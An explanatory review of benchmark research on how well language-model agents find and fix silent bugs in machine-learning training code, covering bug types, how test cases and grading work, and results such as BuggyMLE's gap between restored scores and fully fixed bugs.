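# How well language models debug unfamiliar machine-learning code: the benchmark evidence

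## What silent bugs in machine-learning code are and how debugging is tested

Debugging means finding out why a program goes wrong and fixing it. In most software, it starts from a visible problem, such as a crash, an error message or a button that does nothing. Machine-learning code, which trains a model on data and then measures how good the model is, often goes wrong without any visible sign. The program finishes and prints a believable score, but the score or the model is wrong. A fault that causes this is called a silent bug.

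Researchers now test whether language models can find and fix silent bugs. The model usually works as an agent, running in a loop with tools such as a shell and a file editor. The code is unfamiliar in that the model did not write it during the current task, though it may have seen it in training. The results depend heavily on where the bugs come from and what counts as success.

### How a training program runs

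A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. A training program first loads examples, each with an input (such as a photograph) and a label (the right answer, such as "cat"). It cleans the examples, splits them into training, validation and test sets, and groups the training examples into batches. The code for these steps is called the data pipeline.

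The training loop then begins. For each batch, the model computes predictions, and a loss function turns the gap between predictions and labels into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimiser uses the gradient to shift each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, `optimizer.zero_grad()` clears the old gradients, `loss.backward()` computes new ones and `optimizer.step()` changes the parameters.

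One pass through the training set is an epoch. After each epoch, the program typically scores the model on the validation set, which is not used to update the model, and the developer uses that score to choose settings or decide when to stop training. The test set is for the final measurement. In a competition, the organisers keep the test labels secret.

An error message appears only when the computer cannot carry out an operation, for instance when two tables of numbers have sizes that do not fit together. A wrong operation that the computer can carry out produces no message. The wrong result is also hard to recognize because, as Gwardys (2026) points out in *torchtest2*, the code under test is a numerical program whose correct output is unknown. A classifier that scores 87% might have scored 92% without the bug, but nobody would know to expect 92%. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep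 Learning Libraries* (2026) makes the same point about the underlying libraries. Crashes look much the same everywhere, but the correct output depends on the function, the data and the context, so no universal test for correctness exists.

Training can also hide bugs, because the rest of the network still learns and the loss still falls even if a layer is never used or the optimiser lacks some of the parameters. *Plumbline* (2026), which describes a system for checking the training of language models at Amazon, warns that a fault can surface far from its source or never show in the loss. The best-known case is BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 processors. An optimiser bug made copies of the same layer drift apart on different processors, but loss and accuracy looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers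 took 10 days to detect the bug, and found it only because they were investigating another error.

That fault was in a library, not in the developers' own code. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. They traced 32% to the user's own code and another 32% to the framework, the library on which that code runs. Most of the rest came from mathematical operators, hardware and compilers.

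### Common kinds of silent bug

One silent bug is a missing gradient reset. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the old one unless the program calls `zero_grad()` to clear it. Suppose the gradients for one parameter over three batches are 2, −1 and 1. Without the reset, the optimiser receives the running totals 2, 1 and 2, so its second step goes in the wrong direction and its third is twice as large as it should be. Jiang and colleagues found this omission in a real user's training loop, where the symptom was noisy gradients.

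**Inputs and labels shuffled separately.** Programs shuffle their examples so that the batches vary. If the inputs and labels are shuffled into different random orders, a photograph of a cat may be labelled "lorry". The data still has the right size, and the training loss may even fall, since a large network can memorise wrong pairs. Gwardys includes a case of this among real bugs from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers.

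**Dropout left on at evaluation.** Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. It should be off when the program evaluates or uses the model. If it stays on, the model's answer to the same input changes from one run to the next. An attention module in Hugging Face's transformers library had this fault. Developers often check new code by training on a single batch and watching whether the loss drops. When Gwardys deliberately left dropout on in 101 models, that check caught none of them.

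When test data leaks into training, the test score goes up, so nobody has a reason to look for a fault. Duplicates on both sides of the split, even inexact ones, are enough to cause this. *Deep4ge* (Jahan, 2026) trained classifiers to recognise faulty training runs, using 14,227 runs from only 59 programs. A random split would have put runs of the same program on both sides, and a classifier could have scored higher by recognising the program. Jahan therefore kept all runs of each program on one side.

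Numerical instabilities, such as overflow and NaN ("not a number") values, can be just as quiet.

### A perfect model with a score of 50%

Some silent bugs don't change the model but make its measured performance wrong. Suppose a model must label four examples as 1 or 0. The correct labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, and the model predicts all four correctly, so its accuracy is 100%.

Suppose that the predictions are stored as a column, a table with four rows and one column, which programmers write as shape (4,1), while the labels are a plain list of four, shape (4). The program asks where the two are equal. The shapes differ, but PyTorch raises no error. It stretches both to a common shape, four by four, under a rule called broadcasting, and compares every prediction with every label:

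| | Label 1 | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction 1** | match | no | match | no |
| **Prediction 0** | no | match | no | match |
| **Prediction 1** | match | no | match | no |
| **Prediction 0** | no | match | no | match |

That makes 16 comparisons instead of 4. Eight of them match, and the program reports an average of 8/16, or 50%.

The faulty score does not depend on which examples the model got right. A model that got every example wrong, predicting 0, 1, 0, 1, would also score 50%. In general, if a share *p* of the labels and a share *q* of the predictions are 1, the faulty line gives *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). When 90% of both are 1, a perfect model scores 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, which looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre classifier. If the programmer had divided the matches by the number of examples, the first case would have come out at 200% and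 somebody would have noticed the error.

This mistake occurs in real code. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Top_p, top_class = ps.topk(1, dim=1)*, a comparison produces 64 by 64 true-or-false values where the user needs 64, and Gwardys found an accuracy computed on broadcast shapes among the Stack Overflow bugs. Upgrading PyTorch can also cause the mistake. According to its documentation, earlier versions performed certain operations on tensors of different shapes by treating both as flat lists, as long as they had the same number of elements. After an upgrade, a line that had paired elements one to one could broadcast them instead, without any change to the code.

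### Two meanings of "silent"

In the older and broader sense, a bug is silent if it does not stop the program. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), which gathered 77 reproducible cases from 1,168 GitHub issues, uses the word this way, as do Jiang and colleagues and Gwardys. Such bugs are common. Gwardys sorted 28 reproduced PyTorch cases and found that 9 were silent, 13 raised an error and 6 were questions.

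*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of faulty machine-learning repositories, defines silent bugs more narrowly. It calls a bug "visible" if it lowers the validation score and "silent" if it leaves that score intact and spoils only the predictions on the test data. In one case, a label index is off by one. The validation score stays at 0.953 while the test score falls to 0.017, presumably because the validation labels pass through the same faulty code as the training labels and the official test labels do not. Crashes occur only in the benchmark's hardest tier, so in the other tiers even the "visible" bugs are silent in the older sense of not causing a crash.

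A silent bug is any fault that raises no error, so the program finishes, but its result is wrong or worse than it should be. A bug hidden from validation is a silent bug that also leaves the validation score unchanged and shows up only on test data. A developer might notice a missing gradient reset from a poor validation score, but can find the off-by-one index only by reading the code or scoring the test set.

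### The steps of debugging

One small case involves all the steps. A user of Keras, another machine-learning library, trains a network on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. No error appears, but the accuracy stays near 66% and the loss doesn't change. *Noticing* the problem is easy because XOR is a toy problem that a small network can learn perfectly. On a hard problem, 66% might be a fair result.

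*Localising* the fault means naming the file, function or line that contains it, in this case the last layer of the network. *Explaining* it means giving the root cause, the fault whose removal makes the failure go away. The layer applies softmax, which rescales outputs to add up to 1 and suits a choice among more than two classes. With a single output, softmax always gives exactly 1, which would explain why the loss doesn't change. The *repair* is to remove the softmax. *Checking* the repair takes more than one run, because training involves chance and the same code can produce different scores.

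An agent can pass a later debugging step without completing an earlier one. For example, it can raise the score by tuning another setting without fixing the fault. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) measures localisation separately from repair because an agent can write a correct patch with only an imprecise idea of where the fault is, and a patch can pass the tests without being correct.

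*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) measures where agents fail when debugging ordinary interactive software. Averaged over 14 agents, 75.4% of attempts reached the feature that contained the bug, 43.8% found the root cause and 41.0% passed the test for the repair. Nearly all the failures came before the agent found the cause. Some agents saw the failure but did not recognise it. In one task, Claude Opus 5 found a sidebar that was wrongly empty and concluded that this was intended, because the existing tests expected it. Training code has no interface like this to look at, so noticing bugs is probably harder there, but these figures don't measure that.

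Many tests do not measure whether a model can notice that a bug exists. Daxerer and colleagues tell the agent that the program contains one injected bug and ask which line it is on. This isolates localisation, but it also reveals that a bug exists, which the owner of a silently broken training run would not know.

### Where the test cases come from

Test cases are either bugs from real projects or bugs inserted on purpose. The XOR program is a real case from defect4ML, a collection presented in *Bugs in machine learning-based systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023). The collection was built before there were agents to test, for developers of conventional tools that detect and locate faults. It holds 100 bugs from programs written with TensorFlow and Keras, 62 from the code-hosting site GitHub and 38 from Stack Overflow. Each comes with a buggy and a fixed version, the data, a list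 of the exact library versions and a test that triggers the fault. When the symptom is low accuracy, the test usually runs each version 10 times and compares the averages.

Such collections stay small because they take so much work to build. Morovati and colleagues reviewed 1,777 reported bugs from GitHub and 1,296 Stack Overflow posts to get those 100 cases, 62 from GitHub and 38 from Stack Overflow. Reports lacked the data or the library versions, posts contained fragments instead of programs, and some bugs would not appear under the conditions described. Only 10 of the GitHub cases came with tests by the original developers that could confirm the fix. About 3% of the candidates were kept, but some of the others were excluded because they used old Python versions or were unrelated to machine learning, not because they could not be reproduced. Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024), in *Towards Enhancing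 the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, reproduced 148 of the 165 bugs they attempted and identified ten kinds of edit that help to reproduce a reported bug.

As a test for language models, defect4ML has two weaknesses that mattered less in 2023. It leaves out bugs in data and in the frameworks, and every case links to the public page where somebody explains the fix, which a language model may well have read in training.

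An injected bug is a fault that a person or program deliberately puts into working code. The correct repair is therefore known, and the supply of bugs is nearly unlimited. The difficulty is making sure the change does harm. Daxerer and colleagues alter one expression on one line, such as a plus sign or a variable name, and keep the result only if at least one test fails. Jahan applies one of 27 code transformations, trains the faulty and correct programs 15 times each, and keeps the fault only if the two sets of accuracies differ significantly and by at least half a standard deviation.

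In BuggyMLE, a language model explores a working repository and inserts faults wherever they seem plausible. A set of changes is kept only if the program crashes or its score falls by more than three standard deviations of the clean code's normal variation (or by at least 10% where that variation is unmeasured). A second procedure, the oracle, undoes changes until the score recovers, then applies each change alone to the clean code. Changes that have an effect on their own count as bugs, and the rest are decoys.

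Gwardys tests a checking tool, not a language model. The test compares each sabotaged model with its healthy twin and doesn't count alarms that both set off. One rival tool, which watches training for warning signs, raised an alarm on 66% of the sabotaged models. Excluding alarms that the healthy twins also set off lowered that figure to 43%.

Injected bugs may not resemble natural ones, as Jahan concedes, and Gwardys's results give some support to this concern. The tool detected 78% of injected bugs on unseen model families, but only 3 of 28 real cases from Stack Overflow and 3 of 18 silent errors collected by Jiang and colleagues were of a kind such a tool could detect. Most of the real silent bugs were outside the model, in the training loop, the data pipeline or the framework, where Gwardys had injected few.

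### How a test decides that a bug is fixed

The simplest way to grade debugging is to check whether the agent names the faulty line. In the study by Daxerer and colleagues, the agent submits one line number with an explanation, and the number is either right or wrong. This takes little effort and no subjective judgment, but the bug must be on a particular line, so the method doesn't work for omissions such as a missing `zero_grad()` call.

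With hidden tests, the grader checks the repair itself by running tests that the agent never saw on the changed code. For a silent bug, someone must first work out the correct behaviour and write a test for it. SilentTrain Bench, a set of tasks in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), does this for training bugs that raise no error, such as an epoch that finishes without processing any batches. The agent receives the complete repository and has to reproduce the bug, fix it and run a command that exercises the repaired behaviour.

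Score recovery does not require a separate test for each bug. The grader runs the repaired program and compares its score with that of the clean code. In BuggyMLE, the repaired program must reach at least 99% of the clean code's score. The method suits machine learning because the score is what the developer ultimately wants. However, it can also reward an agent that found an unrelated improvement, or one that fixed the bugs that hurt the score most but missed a mild one.

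To catch those cases, some benchmarks add a second language model as a judge. SilentTrain Bench has its judge read the patch and the log of what the agent ran alongside the written answer, so that a good explanation without a working repair fails. In BuggyMLE, the judge compares the agent's change at the site of each verified bug with the known fix and decides whether the agent removed the fault or only masked its symptom. Wu and colleagues count a repair as full only if the score recovers, the program still runs the modules that contained the bugs, and the judge finds every verified bug resolved. An agent that restores the whole score but fixes only nine of ten bugs gets no credit under that rule.

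## Three views of how well current models debug machine-learning code

Published results on debugging range from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and there are three broad ways to interpret them. On the optimistic view, current agents can already debug code they did not write, limited mainly by the size of the repair and the time and computing available. On the symptom view, agents often restore the score or make a symptom disappear without finding the root cause. On the sceptical view, present tests differ too much from real failures to support either conclusion. Hardly anyone defends one of these views outright. Most of the support comes from studies that each back only part of a view, often with evidence from ordinary software rather than machine-learning code.

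### The optimistic view: size and budget are the limits

The highest figures come from Daxerer and colleagues, who asked in October 2026 whether coding agents still benefit from a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program, stepping through it and inspecting its values. They inserted 610 faults into 144 correct Python solutions to puzzles from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. The programs are short, with a median of 8 lines for easy puzzles and 19 for hard ones. One computes the best profit from buying a share and selling it later, by subtracting the lowest price so far from the current price. The faulty version adds the two prices. It runs without an error but returns infinity, because the lowest price is initially set to infinity.

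The agents received the puzzle's description and the faulty program, but not the tests. In the basic setting, they could not run anything and had to find the faulty line by reading the code. In other runs, they were either allowed or instructed to execute scripts and use the debugger.

High scores on public puzzles might only mean that the models had seen the solutions in training, so the researchers rewrote every program in five ways that don't change its behaviour. They renamed variables, wrote constants and statements in roundabout forms, restructured loops and conditions, inserted distracting code and comments, or combined these changes. They kept a rewritten program only if the correct version still passed every test, the faulty version failed at the same point as before, and undoing the fault repaired the faulty version.

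| Model | Original code, reading only | Rewritten code, reading only | Rewritten code, told to use the debugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% |

Daxerer and colleagues call this the "accuracy ceiling". Reading alone finds almost every fault, so a debugger can add very little. On rewritten code, the debugger removed about 60% of Luna's and Qwen's remaining errors, but this raised their accuracy by only 2.1 and 1.3 percentage points, and the agents used 15 to 27 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Of 60 checked answers that named the exact line, 59 also explained the fault correctly, so the agents were not just guessing lines.

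The rewriting also gave fairly clear evidence that the models were not matching remembered text. Renaming variables left only 40% of the original four-symbol sequences intact, yet accuracy barely changed. Restructuring loops and conditions caused most of the losses in accuracy. In about 70% of the new errors there, the model wrongly placed the bug in a condition that the rewrite had turned into a double negative, which looks suspicious to a reader who knows that the program contains a bug. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzle's description stayed the same, so a model could still recognise the puzzle and recall how its solution works.

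The other half of the optimistic case is that the size of the repair and the time allowed limit what models can fix. Wu and colleagues found that the size of the required fix was the best predictor of difficulty across eight public coding benchmarks. In BuggyMLE, the best rate of full repair falls from 95% with one bug to 9% with 23 to 60 bugs. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) had agents repair damaged neural networks by editing the parameters directly. Allowing two hours instead of 25 minutes raised one model's average recovery from 25% to 83%.

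In its product announcement for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it has since replaced, OpenAI wrote that its team "used early versions to debug its own training", as Dataconomy reported. That statement would be true even if engineers had noticed the problems themselves and given the model a part of the code they already suspected.

### Whether the LeetCode result carries over to silent bugs

LeetCode puzzles are general software and don't involve training a model. Still, a missing error message is less of an obstacle than it might seem. The share-price program raises no error, and the agents never saw it fail a test, but they had an exact description of the correct result.

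Some silent bugs in training code are similar. A missing call to `zero_grad()`, or a softmax on a single output, breaks conventions that any competent reader of such code knows. Other bugs depend on something outside the code. BuggyMLE's off-by-one label index may look wrong only when compared with the official test labels, and duplicates are visible only in the data. Daxerer and colleagues warn that their findings do not extend directly to programs with many files, incomplete specifications or faults spread over several statements. Real training code often has at least the first two.

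A test on larger software shows how much the description matters. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, gave agents 100 real repositories, including the libraries NumPy and scikit-learn, and asked them to find and fix all the bugs. The 4,068 target bugs were real ones that developers later fixed, but the agents received no report of any of them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. On 20 of the repositories, the researchers then tried giving it various hints:

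| What the agent received | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| The files to change | 11.0% |
| The lines to change | 19.2% |
| Users' reports of what goes wrong | 75.3% |
| Reports and lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

Telling the agent what goes wrong helped far more than telling it where the fault is. This largely explains the gap between the 98% on LeetCode and the 4.7% here, since the LeetCode agents knew both that a bug existed and what the program should do. Agents seem able to repair most faults once they know the correct behaviour, but much less able to identify incorrect behaviour in a large repository on their own.

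The 4.7% probably understates their ability somewhat, because an agent gets no credit for fixing a bug that is not on the list. But most bugs remain unfixed even with more attempts. On the five repositories with the most bugs, one attempt by the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 1.6% of the bugs, and ten independent attempts together fixed 4.1%.

The LeetCode result should therefore carry over to silent bugs where convention or documentation makes the correct behaviour clear, but there is little reason to expect it to hold where the correct behaviour has to be inferred from the data or from a disappointing score.

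### The symptom view: repairs that miss the cause

A program can pass its tests again for the wrong reason. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines 12 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, that no agent had solved even though the developers' fix was simple. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they patched the symptom or misjudged the scope of the fix.

One of those bugs, in the plotting library matplotlib, doubled a figure's resolution when a user saved and reloaded the figure on certain Macs. The agent adjusted the resolution in four files of display code, while the developers changed three lines in the code that saves the figure. The study selected tasks that every agent had failed, so it illustrates such failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

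A fix that addresses only the symptom can also pass the tests and cause trouble later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which some code relied on a command that exists only in Python 2. The developer fixed this once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places that the current task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. On a later task, the agent succeeded when it built on the developer's version and failed when it built on its own.

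Even a correct patch is weak evidence that the diagnosis behind it was correct. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) gave repair agents explanations of how failures arose, and the agents fixed more bugs. Yet about half of the sampled explanations named no cause near the actual fault. The agents may have found the cause on their own after a poor hint, but anyone who judged the diagnoses by the repairs would have rated the diagnoses too highly.

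*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also tests diagnosis separately from repair, because a patch may only suppress a symptom. It asks agents to name the blocks of code responsible for 120 real failures in distributed systems, which run across many machines. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, identified 86.1% of the right files and 72.6% of the right blocks, but fewer than half of the blocks it named were correct.

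One possible reason, based on the agents' records, is that agents settle early on where to look. Only 26 of 124 runs ended with a diagnosis outside the first two source files that the agent had opened. For one failure in ZooKeeper, a coordination service, the failure report emphasised voting among servers. Agents narrowed their search to the folder for voting code, found a coherent but wrong explanation there and missed the cause in the folder above.

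These figures support a moderate form of the symptom view. Agents settle on plausible explanations too early, but a model that finds nearly three quarters of the responsible blocks is usually doing more than treating symptoms.

Models debugging machine-learning code use the score, rather than tests, to judge their fixes. On BuggyMLE's ten-bug tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92% of the clean score on average but fully repaired only 14% of the programs. In Bench the Weights, agents often undid correct edits because the score had not yet changed.

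### The sceptical view: tests unlike real failures

Two studies suggest that agents do far better once somebody tells them that something is wrong.

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real software changes that introduced a defect, which developers typically fixed about three months later. In 129 cases, the defect produces a wrong result without an error. The agents received the original task but no mention of the defect. Averaged over 11 models, they completed the task 60.7% of the time but did so without the defect only 14.8% of the time, or in about a quarter of the completed tasks. When the researchers described the defect, the average success rate was 91.2%.

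The comparison is limited because it uses only defects that the human developers also missed, which selects for hard ones, and because the agents were writing new code instead of debugging somebody else's.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied programs that agents write to play a game or run a service without further help from a model. The agents also wrote checks meant to raise an alarm if the program's assumptions stopped holding. The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs failed. In four of five domains, the checks missed at least half of the failures. But when the researchers called the agents back without saying what had changed, OpenAI's Codex repaired most of the failures its checks had missed, including all 55 in AppWorld, a simulated set of office and consumer apps.

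The original instructions asked for checks but, outside AppWorld, did not explain what they were for. When the researchers added that only a broken check would call the agent back, the share of failures missed by Codex's new programs fell from 69% to 6% in one game and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models still missed at least 84% after the same explanation. So a few sentences in the prompt can change a strong model's test result from near-total failure to near-total success. This is the best argument for the sceptical view, because the prompts in most debugging benchmarks contain information that the owner of a failing training run would not have.

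Performance also depends on how much the failure report reveals. In DistDebug-Bench, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the responsible blocks when the report named the faulty method but lacked a stack trace (the list of calls that led to a crash), and 65.6% when it named neither the method nor its file. Jiang, Liu and colleagues complain that most benchmarks use small, self-contained code and grade only the patch, so they built a better one.

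Doubts about the tests weaken the optimistic view more than the symptom view. Some tests are easier than real work because they tell the agent that there is a bug, or give it an exact description or a target score. An agent that passes such a test may still fail in practice, and one that fails it will probably fail in practice too. But other test conditions are harder than real work, such as a 25-minute limit or dozens of bugs to fix at once. When Lieret and colleagues gave the agent the relevant lines and a separate run for each bug, it fixed 39.2% of the bugs instead of 19.2%.

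### Where the views part

One disagreement is about how reliably a restored score shows that the bugs have been fixed. If programs that regain the clean code's score nearly always have every bug fixed, score recovery is a fair measure of debugging, and high recovery figures support the optimistic view. If many still contain bugs, the symptom view is closer to the truth.

Testing agents on naturally occurring silent bugs in real code would also help decide between the three views. If agents found a high proportion of these bugs without a bug report, that would be strong evidence for the optimistic view. If they caught only the bugs that lower a visible score, that would fit the symptom view. If they did well on injected bugs but poorly on natural ones, that would support the sceptics.

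Faults in computer arithmetic and in large training runs are a harder case because the failure may appear far from its source. Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can make NaN values go away while the operation that produced them stays in the code. If most repairs are like this, the evidence favors the symptom view. It favors the optimistic view if agents name the faulty operation, and do so more often when they have more time. Success on small programs but not on runs across hundreds of processors would suggest that the usual tests are too small to be informative.

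Benchmarks of general machine-learning engineering, in which an agent builds or improves a model, are relevant only if a good score requires debugging and can't be achieved by replacing a faulty component without diagnosing it. The optimists could cite those scores if the models that lead on them also lead on debugging tests, but a weak match between the two rankings would favour the sceptics.

The most direct evidence would be a record of real failures, such as those inside AI companies, and of what the agent knew at the start of each. If agents diagnosed those failures about as often as the benchmarks predict, the sceptical view would be much weaker. The remaining dispute would be whether the repaired failures stay fixed, as the optimists would expect, or come back in another form. A large mismatch would favour the sceptics, even if agents did better at work than in the tests.

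## Whether restoring the score means finding the bugs

In BuggyMLE, Wu and colleagues graded each program on whether its score was restored and on whether its bugs were fixed. The two grades agree when a program has one bug. Among programs with ten bugs, most of those whose score Claude Opus 5.5 restored still contained at least one bug.

### How BuggyMLE makes its tasks

The programs come from 22 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts contests to build the most accurate model for a given data set. The tasks include spotting skin cancer in photographs, recognising whale calls and predicting taxi fares. The competitions supply data and a scoring script but no program, so Wu and colleagues built a working repository of several files for each one. On average, these clean repositories would place at the 49th percentile of the human leaderboard, so they leave room for improvement.

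The injector, the language model that puts in the bugs, often added a comment to justify a change. It made 364 changes in its first round, and 97 of them, about a quarter, made no real difference to the test score when the oracle tested each one alone.

The researchers made easier versions by removing bugs one at a time and saving the program when ten, five and one harmful bugs remained. For the hardest tier, they expanded each clean repository to about twice its size and had 23 to 60 bugs inserted into each. Of the 1,068 bugs in this tier, 1,042 were harmful on their own.

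The agent under test, called the solver, receives the faulty repository, a shell and tools for editing files. It also receives the competition's description, the required format for its predictions and the score that the clean program reaches. It doesn't see the clean code or any description of the bugs. The clean program's score helps the solver tell when something is still wrong, but also gives it an obvious point to stop.

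Each model had one attempt at each program, so a tier has 22 runs and each program accounts for 4.5 percentage points. The Claude models ran without extended thinking, and the researchers did not test any OpenAI models. The results may therefore understate what the best current agents can do.

### Recovery and progress

Wu and colleagues measure how far the score has come back in two ways:

recovery = repaired score ÷ clean score

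progress = (repaired score − buggy score) ÷ (clean score − buggy score)

For measures where lower is better, they turn the recovery fraction upside down. They also limit progress to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the clean program scores 0.95 and the buggy one 0.90. An agent that does nothing has a recovery of 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, and zero progress. An agent that raises the score to 0.94 has 98.9% recovery and 80% progress. Full repair requires at least 99% recovery, which here means a score of at least 0.9405, or 81% progress.

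A program with a milder bug can meet the 99% threshold without being fixed. If the buggy program scores 0.945, its recovery is already 99.5%. BuggyMLE can contain such bugs because it counts a change as harmful if it worsens the score by at least three standard deviations, which can be much less than 1% of a stable program's score. In these cases, the result depends entirely on the judge model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

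Part of any recovery figure would be there even if the agent had changed nothing, so average recovery figures overstate what the agents' work achieved.

### What agents restored and what they fixed

| Bugs per program | Opus 5.5: full repair | Opus 5.5: recovery | Opus 5.5: bugs fixed | Sonnet 5.5: full repair | Sonnet 5.5: recovery | Sonnet 5.5: bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
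| 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 27.3% | 85.5% | 77.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% | 80.9% | 31.8% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| 23–60 | 9.1% | 77.8% | 54.9% | 0% | 64.3% | 86.3% |

It is uncertain which of the two models does better on programs with ten bugs. Sonnet fully repaired seven programs and Opus three, but the 95% confidence interval for three successes in 22 runs is about 3% to 35%. The drop in success from one bug to ten is far too large to be chance.

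With ten bugs in each program, Opus 5.5 restored 14 of the 22 programs to at least 99% of the clean score, but fully repaired only three of them. The other 11 each still had at least one bug. Opus ended every one of these runs itself before reaching the limit of 80 turns.

In the hardest tier, the two measures rank the models in opposite orders. Sonnet fixed 86.3% of the bugs and recovered 64.3% of the score, while Opus fixed only 54.9% of the bugs but recovered 77.8% of the score.

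Some of the missed bugs barely lower the score. Strong models also improve other parts of the program, since the clean code is mediocre and leaves room for improvement. For example, a better classifier can make up for a labelling bug that the agent never noticed. With one bug, Opus's repaired programs reached the 57th percentile on average and beat the clean code in 14 of 22 competitions. With ten bugs, they beat it in 10 of 22.

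Wu and colleagues found a smaller gap between restoring the score and removing the bugs in a larger experiment, which ran six models on 200 other repositories. They set the amount of damage by the number of hunks, or separate blocks of changed lines. On the 190 repositories that came from automatically generated Kaggle tasks, with ten hunks each, 69% of Claude Opus 5 runs regained the clean score, and 53% of runs both regained it and removed the verified bugs. About three quarters of the runs that restored the score therefore also removed the bugs, compared with 3 of 14 for Opus 5.5 on the ten-bug tier.

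Ten hunks contain fewer than ten bugs, which probably explains much of the difference. In the first round of injections for the 22 Kaggle programs, each change spanned 1.6 hunks on average, and about a quarter of the changes were harmless. At those rates, ten hunks would contain about five real bugs. The grading was also looser, because the model that had injected the bugs reviewed the whole repair once instead of checking each bug separately.

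How much an unfixed bug matters depends on what kind it is. Some of BuggyMLE's bugs are bad settings. One program identifies who wrote a horror story, and its ten bugs include a vocabulary limited to the 3,000 most frequent words and a smoothing constant of 5.0 instead of 0.2. Nothing in the code shows that 5.0 is wrong. If an agent reaches the clean score without changing that constant, its user may have no reason to complain. Another bug in the same program cuts the training texts to 120 characters but leaves the test texts whole. This is a clear mistake, and it will do damage again when someone reuses the data-loading code.

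Research on ordinary software supports both concerns. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 agent-written patches that passed the original tests in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, but failed stronger ones. The logic was wrong in 47% of them, and the fix was incomplete in 35%. But 53 of the 500 sets of stronger tests required details of the developers' own fix and had to be corrected. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues, a patch that differs from the reference fix is not necessarily wrong. Someone still has to check it against the requirements in the issue.

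### How missed bugs add up

Full repair requires fixing every bug, so its rate falls quickly as the number of bugs rises, even if no single bug gets harder. If an agent fixes each bug with probability *q*, independently of the others, it fixes all *n* bugs with probability *qⁿ*. Opus 5.5's full repair rate of 31.8% at five bugs would imply a *q* of about 80%, since 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33. Its rate of 13.6% at ten bugs would imply about 82%.

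Wu and colleagues also had the judge count the individual bugs that each model fixed. For Opus 5.5 the count was 82.7% at five bugs and 80.9% at ten, very close to the implied rates. The calculation can also be run the other way, from the counted bugs to the expected share of full repairs:

| Model and tier | Bugs fixed | Full repair expected if independent | Full repair observed |
|---|---|---|---|
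| Opus 5.5, 5 bugs | 82.7% | 38.7% | 31.8% |
| Opus 5.5, 10 bugs | 80.9% | 12.0% | 13.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5, 5 bugs | 77.3% | 27.6% | 27.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5, 10 bugs | 84.1% | 17.7% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10 bugs | 22.3% | under 0.001% | 13.6% |

For the two Claude models, compounding explains most of the collapse in full repairs, because a full repair requires fixing every bug in a program. Opus misses about one bug in five, so it will probably miss at least one in a program with ten. The effect is even clearer for Sonnet, which fixed about the same share of bugs in the hardest tier as in the easiest, but whose full-repair rate fell from 91% to zero.

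The assumption that a model fixes each bug independently can fail badly. Gemini 3.8 Flash fully repaired three of the 22 ten-bug programs but made no improvement in 17, so its successes were concentrated in a few programs. Opus 5.5 showed a somewhat similar pattern in the hardest tier, where it fixed 54.9% of bugs. If those fixes were independent, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of fully repairing even a program with 23 bugs, yet it fully repaired two programs.

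Assuming that an agent fixes each bug independently ignores differences between programs, which raise the full repair rate, and differences between bugs, which lower it. If an agent fixes 80% of bugs in programs with five bugs each, independence implies that it fully repairs 33% of the programs. The rate would be 80% if the agent fixed every bug in four out of five programs and none in the fifth. It would be zero if every program had four easy bugs and one that the agent never found. The good fit of the independence assumption for Opus at ten bugs may mean that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

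Bugs also affect one another, and fixing some can make the rest easier to notice. In one run on the horror-story program, a small model that Wu and colleagues had trained repaired seven bugs in a single turn. The loss fell to 0.4289, still above the clean program's 0.4156. The model inferred from this gap that more bugs remained, then fixed the last three.

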